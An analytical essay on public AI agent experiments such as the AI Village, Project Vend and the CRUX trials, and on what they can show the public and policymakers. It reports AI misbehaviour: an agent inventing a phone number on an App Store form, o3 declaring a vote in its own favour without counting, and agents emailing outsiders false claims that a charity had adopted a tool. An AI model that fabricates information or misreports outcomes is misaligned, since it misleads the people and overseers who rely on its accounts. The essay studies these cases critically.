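# Public AI Agent Experiments as Evidence for Policy and Public Understanding

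## What the public agent experiments are

Public agent experiments are long runs of AI agents in settings that outsiders can watch, visit or follow through published records. The best-known ones date from 2025 and 2026: a livestream of an AI model playing a Pokémon game, a "village" of agents that share a group chat, a small shop in a company's office, a boutique in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. An AI company, a start-up and a charity run them to find out how agents behave over weeks or months. To varying degrees, they also want the public to see this behavior, though people disagree about how useful that is.

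### How an AI agent works

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, email or a payment account. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on the same kind of model. The model takes in text and images and produces text (Binksmith, *How the AI Village works*), so other software, called the scaffold (some developers say "harness"), has to turn that text into actions. The scaffold also gives the model its tools, memory and instructions.

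Suppose an AI agent runs an office shop with the tools that Anthropic's *Project Vend* lists for a real one, and a customer writes in the office chat that the chocolate milk has run out. The scaffold assembles a prompt, which is the text the model will read. It contains the standing instructions (earn a profit, and don't let the balance fall below zero), the agent's notes on stock and cash, and the customer's message. The model replies in a fixed format that picks one tool and specifies how to use it, such as an email to a wholesaler ordering thirty cartons. The scaffold sends the email, adds the result to the prompt and returns the updated prompt to the model. The model then picks the next action, perhaps a second email asking a human worker to put the cartons on the shelf for an hourly fee. It may then write a note that chocolate milk sells fast. This loop repeats thousands of times in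 a long run.

An agent needs notes because a model can read only so much text at once (its context window), and a month of shop messages would overflow it. In the AI Village, the project that Binksmith describes, the scaffold prompts each agent after every 40 actions to write down what it needs to keep. The agent then starts a fresh session with those notes in its prompt and most of the earlier text gone. When the notes grow too long, the agent has to shorten them. Kozobarich (2026), in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, followed the Village as an outside observer and found that conclusions survive this shortening, but the doubts attached to them can be lost. Binksmith also mentions that an agent will occasionally forget that it has a Twitter account and never post there again.

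An outsider always sees a model and a scaffold working together, and a better scaffold can improve the performance of an unchanged model. The Village's organisers tested this by running a second copy of one model, Claude Opus 4.5, in a different general-purpose scaffold, and noticed no major difference over four months. But Binksmith grants that software built for one domain, such as a single video game, can help dramatically, and then it is hard to tell how much of the success is due to the programmer.

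A run is one continuous attempt at a goal by an agent or a group of agents. The log is the record of what the agent read, wrote and did during the run. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), which surveys ten projects of this type, reports that the log of a long task can reach hundreds of millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). An intervention is any human action during a run that helps, corrects or restarts the agent. If an agent is running a shop and an employee tells it that it has misread its stock list, that is clearly an intervention. It is harder to decide whether to count the help of a worker who carries the cartons, because the shop's designers planned for that help and told the agent about it in advance. Kapoor and colleagues warn that without careful records of who intervened and when, headline results can overstate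 how much an agent did alone.

### The main experiments

Claude Plays Pokémon was the first of these experiments, and it differs from the others because a video game is hardly a real setting in the way a shop is. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, began streaming it in February 2025 on Twitch, a live-video site. Its developer, David Hershey, helps Anthropic's customers build agents and had started it as a side project the year before. He explains in Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* that he wanted to understand how Claude handles very long tasks. The Information reported that Hershey's tests had become a popular pastime inside Anthropic, and that the company made the project public so more people could enjoy it.

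Viewers see a paragraph of Claude's reasoning, then a button press, then another paragraph. Because Claude so often misread the pixel art, Hershey gave it two aids, an overlay that helps it make sense of the game's screen and a way to read the game's memory.

In early 2025, the stream showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet stuck for about 80 hours in Mt. Moon, a cave maze near the start of the game. A viewer's write-up, *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, puts it at 78 hours on the second attempt and describes the agent going in loops, trying to talk to opponents it had already beaten, and inching along solid walls in search of exits. For comparison, Kapoor and colleagues say that most children finish the entire game in around 25 hours. That comparison is a bit shaky because it relies on a website of playing times, and a reader who replied to the write-up, citing a similar figure of 26 hours, doubted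 that it represents an average player. The same reader remembered failing, at eight or nine, to find the way out of the game's first room.

People who watched the same stream drew very different lessons from it. Hershey considered it a success because an older Claude model could not even get the game going, and this one abandoned its wrong assumptions sooner. The write-up described a system that could reason well for a minute at a time but could not plan, and suggested that AI would need some new paradigm to reach general human ability within two years. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026, with a somewhat different scaffold. Later that year, Anthropic cited another Pokémon game as evidence that its Claude Fable 5 model needs less scaffolding than its predecessors. qingze, a blogger who replicated part of that run, confirmed the result but noticed that the model had written down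 in its reasoning which city to visit and whom to talk to 141 turns before the game supplied the item that sends a player there. Presumably the model knew the plot from its training.

AI Digest, a project of the charity Sage, has run the AI Village every weekday since 1 April 2025. Each agent has its own computer, email account and GitHub account (for storing code), and the agents talk in a group chat. On most Mondays the organisers post a new goal, such as organising an event or competing to sell merchandise. The project began with four agents running for two hours a day. By the time Kozobarich wrote about it in 2026, it had 27 agents running for eight hours a day. Anyone can watch live or read summaries of past goals, and researchers can download more than a year of logs.

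Until August 2025, viewers could write in the agents' chat, where some helped, some sent the agents off on random quests and a few trolled them. The organisers closed the chat to viewers once newer models could act independently. Binksmith estimates that the organisers now send perhaps one to four steering messages a week after the opening one, all visible in the chat. An agent must also get their approval before contacting anyone who has not written to it first. They introduced this rule because agents kept overestimating how much strangers would value hearing from them.

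AI Digest is the most explicit of the organisers about wanting to inform people. It says that policymakers and the public must be well informed for society to benefit from AI and limit its risks, and that reading papers or reports is no substitute for exploring actual AI interactions.

Outsiders could see much less of Project Vend. For about a month in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and a tablet for self-checkout, and its customers were Anthropic employees. The agent's email tool could not reach the outside world, and Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without making this apparent to the agent. A later phase added locations and newer models, and *Wall Street Journal* staff tried to trick the agent. For the first month,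 however, the public depends on what the organisers chose to publish.

Anthropic said it ran the project to get better data on whether AI models can work for days or weeks without human help, because models that cannot are of limited use to a business. Andon Labs had already built Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business for testing AI models. The office shop tested how well the simulation carried over to physical goods and real customers.

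Andon Labs then moved out of the office and put agents in charge of whole shops and cafés. Fortune (2026) describes the premise as one in which no human would make the decisions, though humans would still do the physical work. Andon Market opened in San Francisco on 1 April 2026, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Blooloop's *Andon Market* reports that the company had signed a three-year lease and left the rest to an agent named Luna, which designed the shop and advertised for staff. The shop is open to the public. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes what looked like an ordinary boutique, with human attendants greeting customers and restocking the shelves.

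The Stockholm café followed on 18 April, according to Business Today (2026). Its agent, Mona, uses Google's Gemini model and handles nearly everything from hiring to inventory, while human baristas make and serve the coffee (The Star, *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe*, 2026). A customer could easily drink a coffee there without learning that an AI agent runs the café.

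Andon Labs has given several different reasons for running these places. According to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*, it speaks of "stress-testing" agents by giving them "real tools and real money", and it describes the café as a controlled experiment. In Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, co-founder Lukas Petersson says the San Francisco shop is meant to make people consider what is coming while humans can still shape it. The company also has a commercial interest in AI-run businesses. On Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, a profile page at the start-up investor that backs the company, Andon Labs says it is building a "Safe Autonomous Organization" and dismisses safety from humans in the loop as a mirage.

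### Information or stories?

Do these experiments inform the people who follow them, or do they mainly produce stories? Both answers look plausible at first sight.

Much public discussion of AI progress relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically scored tasks that developers use to compare many models. Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmark scores can be too high or too low. Developers can train a model for any task precise enough to score automatically, which inflates its score. An agent that could do the job may also score too low because it fails at something incidental, such as a CAPTCHA (the puzzle websites use to keep out automated visitors). They propose supplementing benchmarks with "open-world evaluations", long, real-world tasks that people judge mainly by reading logs, and they expect these to give policymakers early warning of what agents will soon do widely.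 One of the co-authors works at AI Digest and so has an interest in the argument, but its merits don't depend on who makes it. A test designer would have trouble inventing in advance all the late deliveries and haggling customers that a real shop has.

A legislator needs no training in statistics to understand a café that loses money. Government readers do seem to be paying some attention. AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* names the US Department of Energy and DSIT, Britain's science and technology ministry, among its readers. Nextgov/FCW, which covers technology in the US government, was still covering the café in November 2026, when it published *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026), a report on the café's finances. Neither fact shows whether any official learned something from the experiments.

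The sceptical answer is that the experiments produce anecdotes and publicity. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, finds the Andon Labs projects interesting and notes that they "often throw out amusing anecdotes". He shared a passage about Mona ordering 120 eggs for a café that has no stove. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, sees no clear purpose in the San Francisco shop except to market the start-up behind it, and admits that covering the story helps the company. An odd episode gets publicity for the company and readers for the newspaper, whether or not it is typical.

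Even sympathetic observers such as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that critics can easily dismiss such evaluations as unscientific, because each usually consists of one run that nobody can cleanly reproduce, and often the only account of it comes from the people who ran it. Selection is a problem even where the organisers publish nearly everything. Binksmith writes that the Village team can show only a fraction of what its agents do, and that the team itself misses a great deal. The story of the café's 120 eggs is repeated without saying how many orders Mona placed in those weeks or how many of them were sensible, and a reader would need both numbers to conclude much about whether an AI agent can stock a kitchen.

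## Demonstration, experiment and evaluation

Organisers and reporters call the same agent-run shop or livestream an experiment, a demonstration or a test, but these terms imply different kinds of evidence. A demonstration is a run shown to an audience to make a point. For example, a developer who has watched an agent book flights fifty times might have it book one on stage, expecting it to work and learning little when it does. An experiment tests a prediction that could be wrong. A researcher might predict that the agent can also book a night train through three countries, then watch it buy the wrong ticket. An evaluation measures a stated capability. The evaluator defines the ability and the criteria for success beforehand (say, buying the cheapest valid ticket without human help), then records how far the agent gets.

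These categories overlap. Most good evaluations are also experiments, since the agent may fail, and an audience can learn something from a failed demonstration that its author didn't intend to show. The categories differ mostly in what the organisers knew and said before the run, which viewers can rarely tell from the footage.

### Two staged crashes

The sociologist Harry Collins examined this problem in *Public Experiments and Displays of Virtuosity* (1988) through two crashes that engineers staged in 1984. Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board was moving spent nuclear fuel by rail in strong containers called flasks, and the public didn't like it. So the board drove a diesel train into a flask at 100 miles per hour in front of television cameras. The flask survived and, according to IFLScience, lost very little pressure. *Crash!* (Collins and Pinch, 2002), a later chapter on the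 same two cases, quotes the board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, who told the cameras straight afterwards that people who still had doubts were "not going to be convinced by anything".

The board staged the crash to answer public concern, according to the magazine Discover, though it looked like an experiment to viewers because the flask might have burst. IFLScience acknowledges that engineers could have learned nearly as much from more conventional tests. Presumably the board would not have invited millions of people to watch if its engineers had much doubt that the flask would survive. It also chose the flask, the speed and the angle of impact, so the crash couldn't show what would happen in a different collision. Collins objected that the board presented a demonstration as if it were an experiment.

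In December 1984, NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration crashed a remotely piloted Boeing 720 in the California desert. Its fuel contained an additive that was supposed to prevent a fireball, but there was one anyway. The plane had come down askew and an obstacle on the ground had cut into an engine, so supporters of the additive could argue that the crash was harsher than they had planned for. Television viewers saw the additive fail, but specialists still had to interpret the result.

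The "displays of virtuosity" in Collins's title are performances that mainly show off the performers' skill. People who watch an aerobatics team loop a plane don't conclude that looping is safe.

Livestreamed agents differ from the train crash in that their outcomes are open, as they are in an experiment. Anthropic did not rehearse Claude's 80 hours in Mt. Moon, and AI Digest doesn't know at the start of a week what its agents will have done by the end of it. But the organisers usually make no claim that the outcome could contradict. Anthropic was free to call the Pokémon stream a success because nobody had announced how far Claude should get. Organisers also have little to lose if an agent's failures attract as many viewers as its successes. "Exploration" is probably the fairest word for most of what happens in the AI Village.

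Virtuosity comes in too, since an audience that watches an agent win with a game-specific scaffold is partly admiring the programmer.

### Witnesses

The train crash was public in that anyone with a television could watch it, but historians of science have a more demanding account of how watching produces knowledge. *Seeing and Believing* (Shapin and Schaffer, 1985), a chapter on the seventeenth-century natural philosopher Robert Boyle, describes how he got people to accept the results of his air pump, a machine that drew the air out of a glass globe. Boyle held that an experience only one man had witnessed could not establish a matter of fact, so he had the pump brought to the Royal Society's meeting rooms. For the most important trials, he named the people present and gave their qualifications. His collaborator Robert Hooke drew up a procedure under which witnesses signed the record. Boyle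 also published his methods so that others could repeat the trials, but more than eight years after the first ones, he admitted that few people had managed to do so.

Shapin and Schaffer think Boyle's way of writing mattered far more than either of these. He described his trials at such length, with engravings of the actual pump and even of a dead mouse inside it, that readers could picture the trials and feel no need to repeat them. Shapin and Schaffer call this virtual witnessing, and Shapin's article *Pump and Circumstance* (1984) treats it as a way to enlarge the public that witnesses an experiment. Boyle reported failed trials and leaking pumps so that readers would trust him not to hide inconvenient results. He also left what he called "a conspicuous interval" on the page between what had happened and his interpretation of it.

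An agent's log takes virtual witnessing further than Boyle could. He had to choose which details to describe, whereas a complete log preserves every message and command, and a reader can search it years later. The Village also has direct witnesses, since anyone can watch it live. But Boyle's best witnesses were professors of mathematics whom he considered competent to judge what they saw. Viewers on Twitch are mostly anonymous, and few could tell whether a clever move came from the model or from its scaffold. Thomas Hobbes, Boyle's opponent, denied that the Royal Society's rooms were a public place. The same objection could apply to the first month of Project Vend, when all the customers worked for the company whose model ran the shop.

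Leaks in Boyle's air pump are a closer parallel. His conclusions depended on people agreeing that the pump was airtight for practical purposes, and Hobbes disputed that it was. Claims about what an agent does alone likewise depend on people agreeing that no human helped, whether through a hint in the chat or a scaffold that solves half the problem. An organiser who records every intervention is doing what Boyle did when he described his seals and their failures.

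The early experimenters were also tempted by spectacle. In 1664, when the Royal Society was expecting a visit from the King, Christopher Wren, who later designed St Paul's Cathedral, wrote to advise on what to show him. He thought a serious experiment might be too dull, and one that merely raised wonder would suit a juggler better than a learned society. Shapin and Schaffer quote his wish for something in between, "whose use and advantage is obvious without a lecture", a description that fits a shop with an AI manager rather well.

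### The framework for open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues want long agent runs to count as evaluations, and they try to say what that would take. They arrange existing methods on a scale. At the simple end, a model answers single questions. Further along come open-ended chats, then agent benchmarks that check only the outcome, then benchmarks for which somebody also reads the logs. Open-world evaluations sit at the far end. Five dimensions determine how close a given run comes to that end:

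- Openness: does the agent deal with live users, services or platforms, or does it work in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment)?
- Complexity and duration: would the task take a person days or weeks, with many steps that depend on one another?
- Number of tasks: are there few enough for people to inspect each one closely?
- Human intervention: may people help when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability in question?
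- Method of evaluation: do the conclusions come mainly from reading logs, or from a single score?

No single dimension decides whether a project counts as an evaluation. Kapoor and colleagues include Claude Plays Pokémon, even though it ran in a sandbox, because it was one very long task that people judged by looking closely. Using an agent in the real world is not always an evaluation. Anthropic used agents to find security flaws in the Firefox browser, but the aim was to fix the browser. Kapoor and colleagues would count such work only if someone had systematically and publicly documented the agent's part in it.

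Their case for the new category starts from the fact that benchmark scores can be too high or too low. Some platforms that host benchmarks are also used for training, and questions from well-known test sets leak into training data, which inflates the scores. Benchmarks also leave out much of what makes real work messy. SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, counts a change to a program as correct if it passes automatic tests, but the people who maintain these programs would reject many of the changes that pass.

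Benchmarks can understate agents' abilities, mainly because of cost. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic spent about $20,000 having Claude write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a machine can run. Nobody can afford to repeat that hundreds of times, so benchmarks use smaller tasks and budgets. Benchmarks also report averages, while Kapoor and colleagues would rather know the best an agent can do with ample resources and a human to clear obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. Their reason is that what works only under favourable conditions today may soon be common.

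Calling this finding the "upper bound" of an agent's ability is slightly misleading. If an agent succeeds, we know that agents can do at least that much. If it fails, we still don't know where the limit is, because it might have succeeded with a better scaffold or a larger budget. A run of this type is therefore more informative when it succeeds. But conditions that make success more likely, such as a generous budget and a helpful human, also make the run more like a demonstration.

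Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in such experiments. A success under favourable conditions is weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go, and each task is run too few times to rank models by the results. Judging open-ended tasks takes a lot of expert time. Even careful readers of a log will miss things, and human help makes it harder to tell what the agent did alone. An agent with internet access may have looked up a solution that it could not have worked out, and because the internet keeps growing, a run of the same task a year later is not comparable.

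They make six recommendations to limit the damage. The first is to state what capability the run measures and what would follow from success. Carlini's compiler shows why this matters. It could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system, and enthusiasts saw this as months of expert work done in days. Critics noted that it failed out of the box on "hello world", the first program most beginners write. Both were right, and they disagreed because nobody had said clearly whether the project was testing an agent's ability to sustain work on a well-defined task or its ability to make software that people could use.

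Evaluators should rehearse with dry runs. A person or an automated system, such as a second agent that flags anomalies, should monitor the actual run live. Evaluators should record when, why and how humans intervene, analyse and publish the logs, and report what the run cost.

The advice about dry runs fits a little awkwardly with the idea of an experiment, because rehearsal is typical of demonstrations. How much this matters depends largely on which part of the task the evaluator rehearses.

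### An agent publishes an iPhone app

Kapoor and colleagues applied their own advice in CRUX #1, the first trial in a series called Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations. They asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The programming was the easy part, and they wanted to know whether the agent could handle the bureaucracy around it, which involved security certificates, screenshots, a privacy policy at a public web address, compliance questionnaires and a review by Apple. The agent would succeed if its app appeared in the store. They also counted interventions, and separated the unavoidable ones from those that exposed a weakness in the agent. CRUX #1 is an evaluation in the strict sense because it tested a named capability against a set criterion for success.

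The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, an off-the-shelf scaffold, on a virtual Mac with its own email and developer accounts. Setup took about eight hours of human work and $50. The team found and fixed faults in the setup during two dry runs, but stopped before submitting anything to Apple. The dry runs therefore did not test the most uncertain step, which was whether Apple would accept the app.

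In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write an app for breathing exercises, publish a privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple took ten days to approve it. Meanwhile, the scaffold woke the agent every five minutes to check on the review. Of a total of about $1,000, development and submission cost $25 and the checking about $975. OpenClaw's default is to wake the agent every 30 minutes, so the total reflects the five-minute setting more than the price of making an app. Partway through, the agent started, unprompted, to hand the checks to subagents (helpers it launches itself) and keep shorter notes. Its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3.

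Humans stepped in five times. In the essay version of the paper, Kapoor and colleagues go through the occasions:

1. The agent had to ask someone to log in to the Apple developer account.
2. Apple blocks simulated clicks on sensitive dialogs, so a human had to approve a two-factor login.
3. OpenClaw crashed, and someone restarted it by hand.
4. A human approved the app's release, as Apple's policy requires.
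5. The agent could not find login details for the developer account that the team had already given it.

They count only the last of these against the agent, because Apple's rules or faulty infrastructure caused the others. The agent had lost track of an access key stored in a hidden location. When a team member suggested reusing the old login details, it searched its memory, found that the key was still there, and carried on without logging in.

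This seems a reasonable way to count, because anyone who uses an agent gets the model and the scaffold together, and a crashed scaffold stops the work whatever the cause. But Kapoor and colleagues themselves describe the crash as a judgment call, and a sceptic could fairly count one intervention against the model and two against the system as a whole.

The count also misses what is arguably a worse mistake. Apple's form asked for a phone number, and the agent made one up, choosing a number reserved for use in fiction. Apple approved the app anyway, and the team discovered the invented number only when they later reviewed the log. They had told the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for human input, and they suspect that this encouraged it to invent a number. Asking for the real one might have counted against it. In the essay's summary, Kapoor and colleagues report two errors,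 one of which required intervention. In the paper's abstract they mention only the intervention, so someone who reads only the abstract won't learn of the other error.

The finished app works, but it has a sound switch that does nothing, and its store page included a screenshot with obvious formatting errors. Apple's reviewers approved both without objection, so the trial did not show how the agent would have handled a rejection.

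A later trial in the series went against the agents, which makes it less likely that the organisers were only picking tasks they expected agents to pass. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 in model credits to answer each. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the results as they would a conference submission. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help, but the graders rejected both of its papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

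Kirgis and colleagues provide some evidence on whether a better scaffold or a bigger budget would have helped. They repeated one of the two tasks with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the scaffold its developer had made for it, and saw nearly all the same failures. In both original runs, the agent left more than half of its credits unspent. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have favoured their own approach. The team published the reviews so that others can judge, but withheld the detailed logs for one of the two questions because the human paper on it was still unpublished. The findings concern only two papers and the models of July 2026, but they show that this kind of evaluation can produce unfavourable results.

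### The AI Village and Project Vend

The list of recommendations by Kapoor and colleagues helps show how much an outsider can check about the AI Village and Project Vend. Both projects began before the list was written, so it would be unfair to fault the organisers for not following it. The table's entries on the Village rest mainly on Binksmith's description of the project. Those on Project Vend rest on Anthropic's account of the first month and on the survey by Kapoor and colleagues.

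| Recommendation | AI Village | Project Vend |
|---|---|---|
| State the capability | Weak: a broad aim of exploring what agents can do, what they tend to do and how they interact | Fair: whether a model can run a small business for days or weeks without human help |
| Document interventions | Good: organisers' messages appear in the group chat, and the general reasons for them are public | Unclear: Kapoor and colleagues give the human role only as "monitoring" |
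| Analyse and release logs | Good: over a year of transcripts, on request | Weak: for the first month, outsiders depend on what the organisers selected |
| Monitor in real time | Partial: humans review proposed messages to strangers | Partial: humans monitored the shop; any automated monitoring is unclear |
| Do dry runs | Partial: organisers test the scaffold and adjust instructions for particular models | Partial: Andon Labs had already built a simulated vending business |
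| Report cost | Good: about $10,000 a month for computing and infrastructure | Missing: Kapoor and colleagues list it as not disclosed |

Some of the good marks need qualifying. The Village's approval rule for messages to strangers is only an instruction, so an agent that forgets it could presumably still email a stranger without approval. This is a concern because Village agents have previously tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.

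The interventions are public, but people who write about the Village may not mention them. Kapoor and colleagues' survey puts the Village's cost at about $50,000 a year, less than half of Binksmith's figure, perhaps because the project has grown. It also describes the human role as "setup-only", which omits the weekly steering messages and the months when viewers could write in the chat. If a team that includes someone from AI Digest can omit these, a reporter on a deadline could easily leave out the human help altogether.

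The two projects have nearly opposite strengths. Outsiders can check many claims about the Village after a run, but the organisers rarely make a prediction beforehand that the run could refute. Project Vend tested a fairly definite question, and the result was unwelcome because the shop lost money in its first phase. Anthropic published that result about its own model, much as Boyle reported his leaking pumps. But outsiders have no complete log to consult if they want to know whether a different supplier or a clearer instruction would have saved the shop.

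Once a log is available, someone still has to analyse it, which can take a lot of work. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* holds thousands of hours of agent activity, and applicants for access must describe what they intend to do with it. Outsiders have begun to write guest posts for AI Digest, including one on how a single Gemini model went wrong in the Village. *Transect* (2026), which presents a tool for reading agent logs, examines one run from the CRUX research trials. The agents in that run produced 13 million tokens, and 89% of these came from subagents that the main agent had delegated work to, so a person who read only the main agent's part would miss most of what happened.

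Most people who follow the Village will read the summaries on its timeline. An AI model writes these, and AI Digest warns that they may be inaccurate. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the agents spent a week struggling with what they thought were bugs in the platform, most of which were their own mistakes in using it. This is probably right, but readers would have to check the transcripts to be sure.

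## Legibility: what an outsider can see by watching

An open archive is of little use to people who can't follow it. Legibility is how far a non-specialist can follow what an agent did and why it succeeded or failed. Transparency requires less, only that a record exists and that outsiders can access it. A country's tax code is transparent, but most taxpayers would struggle to follow it. Understanding requires more than legibility, because the viewer also has to draw the right conclusion.

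People can easily follow a run and still misunderstand it. In late 2025, the AI Village's agents played a chess tournament in which some games ended in checkmate, a result that anyone who knows the rules can follow. But Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (2026) that the only agents to win by checkmate had taken their moves from Stockfish, a chess program that beats any human. A viewer who watched only the board would have concluded that the agents were good at chess.

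### What viewers can open

In the Village's first weeks, one person could have watched every agent's full session in a working day. AI Digest lengthened the sessions from two hours to three in July 2025 and to four in October. By the time Kozobarich wrote about the Village, its 27 agents were producing 216 hours of activity a day, which would take a full-time viewer more than five weeks to watch.

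Besides the livestream, the group chat and the recaps, viewers can open each agent's memory and chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it acts) and replay old sessions. The dataset for researchers contains, by AI Digest's count, about 1.14 million steps of computer use, 123,000 chat messages and 165,000 memory entries. It also includes a dated list of changes to the scaffold, so that researchers can check whether a change in the agents' behavior followed an edited instruction. But the exact prompts are missing and the scaffold's code is not public, so it can be hard to tell why an agent did something.

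The chat is the easiest part to follow but probably the least reliable, because the agents use it to describe their own work. AI Digest advises researchers to treat an agent's narration as a claim and check it against the screenshots. The recaps have a similar weakness, because the model that writes them doesn't see inside the agents' computer sessions.

A recap can leave large gaps. According to AI Digest's recap of an October 2025 goal to reduce global poverty, the agents emailed more than 50 charities and got no replies. Tekofsky later found that one charity had replied twice, and that the agents had badly misrepresented its replies. Someone who read only the recap would not know to look for this.

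A determined outsider can learn more. *The Best Lack All Conviction*, a viewer's write-up, reconstructs one confusing day in November 2025, including a private message that Claude Opus 4.5 had received while the Village was offline. But this takes a lot of time, and AI Digest now offers grants of $1,000 to $6,000 to people who will analyze the data and write up what they find.

### What the organisers have found

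Between April and December 2025, the organisers set 16 goals for 19 models. Tekofsky calls the results existence proofs, meaning they show what agents can do at least once. With human help, the agents raised about $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to a park for an event. Later, with the chat closed to viewers, they recruited 39 people for a psychology experiment of their own design.

According to the recap, the agents needed 126 participants and never set up the conditions they wanted to compare, so the experiment was not the success it sounds like. The failure is very legible, because anyone who knows that an experiment compares one group with another can see what went wrong without knowing anything about language models.

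The organisers also saw rapid improvement. OpenAI's o3, which joined in April 2025, invented a list of 93 contacts for the park event. The other agents accepted that the list existed, and the group wasted more than eight hours on it. Tekofsky saw no such inventions from GPT-5.2 at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 made 18 exhibits for an online museum, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 made eight, though these counts don't measure the exhibits' quality.

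Some of the failures viewers saw in 2025 were mainly trouble using a mouse. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product for sale because it kept clicking in the wrong place. Tekofsky expects agents with this problem to do better on tasks they can complete through text commands. Someone who watched for an hour could therefore have badly underrated the model. Viewers could also have overrated the group because of its busy chat. In the few comparisons the organisers ran, a single agent usually did about as well as the whole Village.

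### Should the Village inform or alarm?

Whether legibility of this kind helps policymakers was the subject of a forum exchange in 2025, under Tekofsky, in *Season 1 Recap*, the organisers' account of the first fundraiser. A sceptic who regularly briefs policymakers on AI risk asked what the project was supposed to achieve. AI Digest's representative gave an argument that runs roughly as follows:

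1. People in policy, the media and AI companies will respond better to AI if they know what current systems can do and where the trends point.
2. Some of the most important abilities are pursuing long, open-ended goals, using a computer in the real world, and working with other agents.
3. Few people can easily see these abilities for themselves. At the time, trying OpenAI's web-browsing agent meant paying $200 a month and then thinking of something for it to do.
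4. Anyone can open the Village and look back through its history.
5. The Village therefore helps people form their own views about AI.

The representative added that this was not an advocacy project. They said the main aim is to make current AI abilities accessible, so the organisers keep one continuous Village instead of repeating runs as researchers would.

The sceptic doubted that seeing these abilities would make officials worry about them. An official who watches agents raise money for charity may see no connection with AI risk, so the sceptic would use a three-minute briefing to show frightening demonstrations instead. The sceptic already had plenty of impressive examples, including a "civilisation" of agents in the video game Minecraft, but needed more meetings with policymakers.

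AI Digest's representative replied that real-world computer use is closer to office work than Minecraft is, and more relevant to the danger of AI systems taking control. News reports had also greatly exaggerated what the Minecraft agents could do. The agents' scaffold let them act in large, ready-made steps, and they looked incapable on video. On frightening demonstrations, the representative thought advocacy was important but liable to distort people's understanding of AI, so some projects should focus on explaining. The sceptic answered that nobody can balance every argument in a short slide deck, and that the other side is trying to persuade people too.

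An official can follow every step of a charity campaign and still find no reason to act. A frightening demonstration has a similar weakness, because the official sees the danger immediately but may not know whether the setup resembles anything in the real world.

A harmless task may also reveal more than the sceptic expects. While the agents were organising their event in the park, viewers encouraged them to vote on whether o3 should remain their leader. o3 announced a result in its own favour without checking. Claude Sonnet 3.7 counted the votes and found that nine of the 13 were against o3. An agent that misreports a vote about its own position might also cause problems in other settings.

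The fourth premise seems the weakest to me in practice, because most people who can open the Village won't. Daniel Kokotajlo, who first proposed the project and gave it $100,000, says in a footnote to *My pitch for the AI Village* (2025) that most people will probably encounter the project's takeaways and stories, not the site itself. AI Digest's representative also mentioned extracting anecdotes for journalists, social media and slide decks. So the episodes that other people select have to be legible to most of the audience.

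Kokotajlo compares the Village to a row of pictures made from the same prompt by successive versions of the image generator Midjourney. Anyone can see the improvement, and a table of scores would convey much less. This is a good argument for showing people things, but an agent's run is harder to judge than a picture because most of it happens out of sight. The conditions also change from year to year. When the organisers repeated the charity goal in 2026, more capable agents raised less money.

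Most people in 2025 had never watched an AI agent at work. A commenter on *My pitch for the AI Village* objected that people can already see ChatGPT and Midjourney getting better, and that AI has plenty of flashy demonstrations. This is less clearly true of agents than of chatbots and image generators.

### When the agent's account is false

Watching agents is least reliable when what they say doesn't match what they do. *Project Sid* (2024), a paper on the Minecraft agents, describes one way this can happen, using a hypothetical agent called Abby that has one model for chatting and another for choosing actions. When a second agent, Bob, asks for a pickaxe, Abby's chat model answers "Sure thing!" but its action model sends it off to explore, and Bob starts mining as if it had the pickaxe. A Village agent uses a single model for both jobs, but it talks in one step and acts in another, so its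 words and actions can still differ. Someone who follows the Village through its chat can therefore be misled in much the same way as Bob.

*What Do We Tell the Humans?* (Tekofsky, 2025) compared what the agents had told people outside the Village with the agents' memories and chains of thought. Over two weeks, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, promoting a benefits eligibility checker and a daily puzzle game. Most of the emails contained false statements. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had invented most of the addresses.

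The worst claims were based on the two replies from Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, both of which turned down the benefits tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it, which Sonnet called "social proof". Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote that Heifer had adopted the tool. Claude Opus 4.1 had correctly understood the rejection it received, and its memory included both that rejection and the claim about social proof. But it later wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool globally.

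Other models look better in this comparison, but they sent far fewer emails. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote seven accurate ones, and GPT-5 wrote seven with some of the same false claims. With the puzzle game, the Claude agents wrote about five to ten emails before they started departing from the facts, so seven may have been too few for Gemini to go wrong. Tekofsky also gives no exact count of the false emails and chose examples partly because they were funny, so the article is better evidence that agents misreport than of how often each model does.

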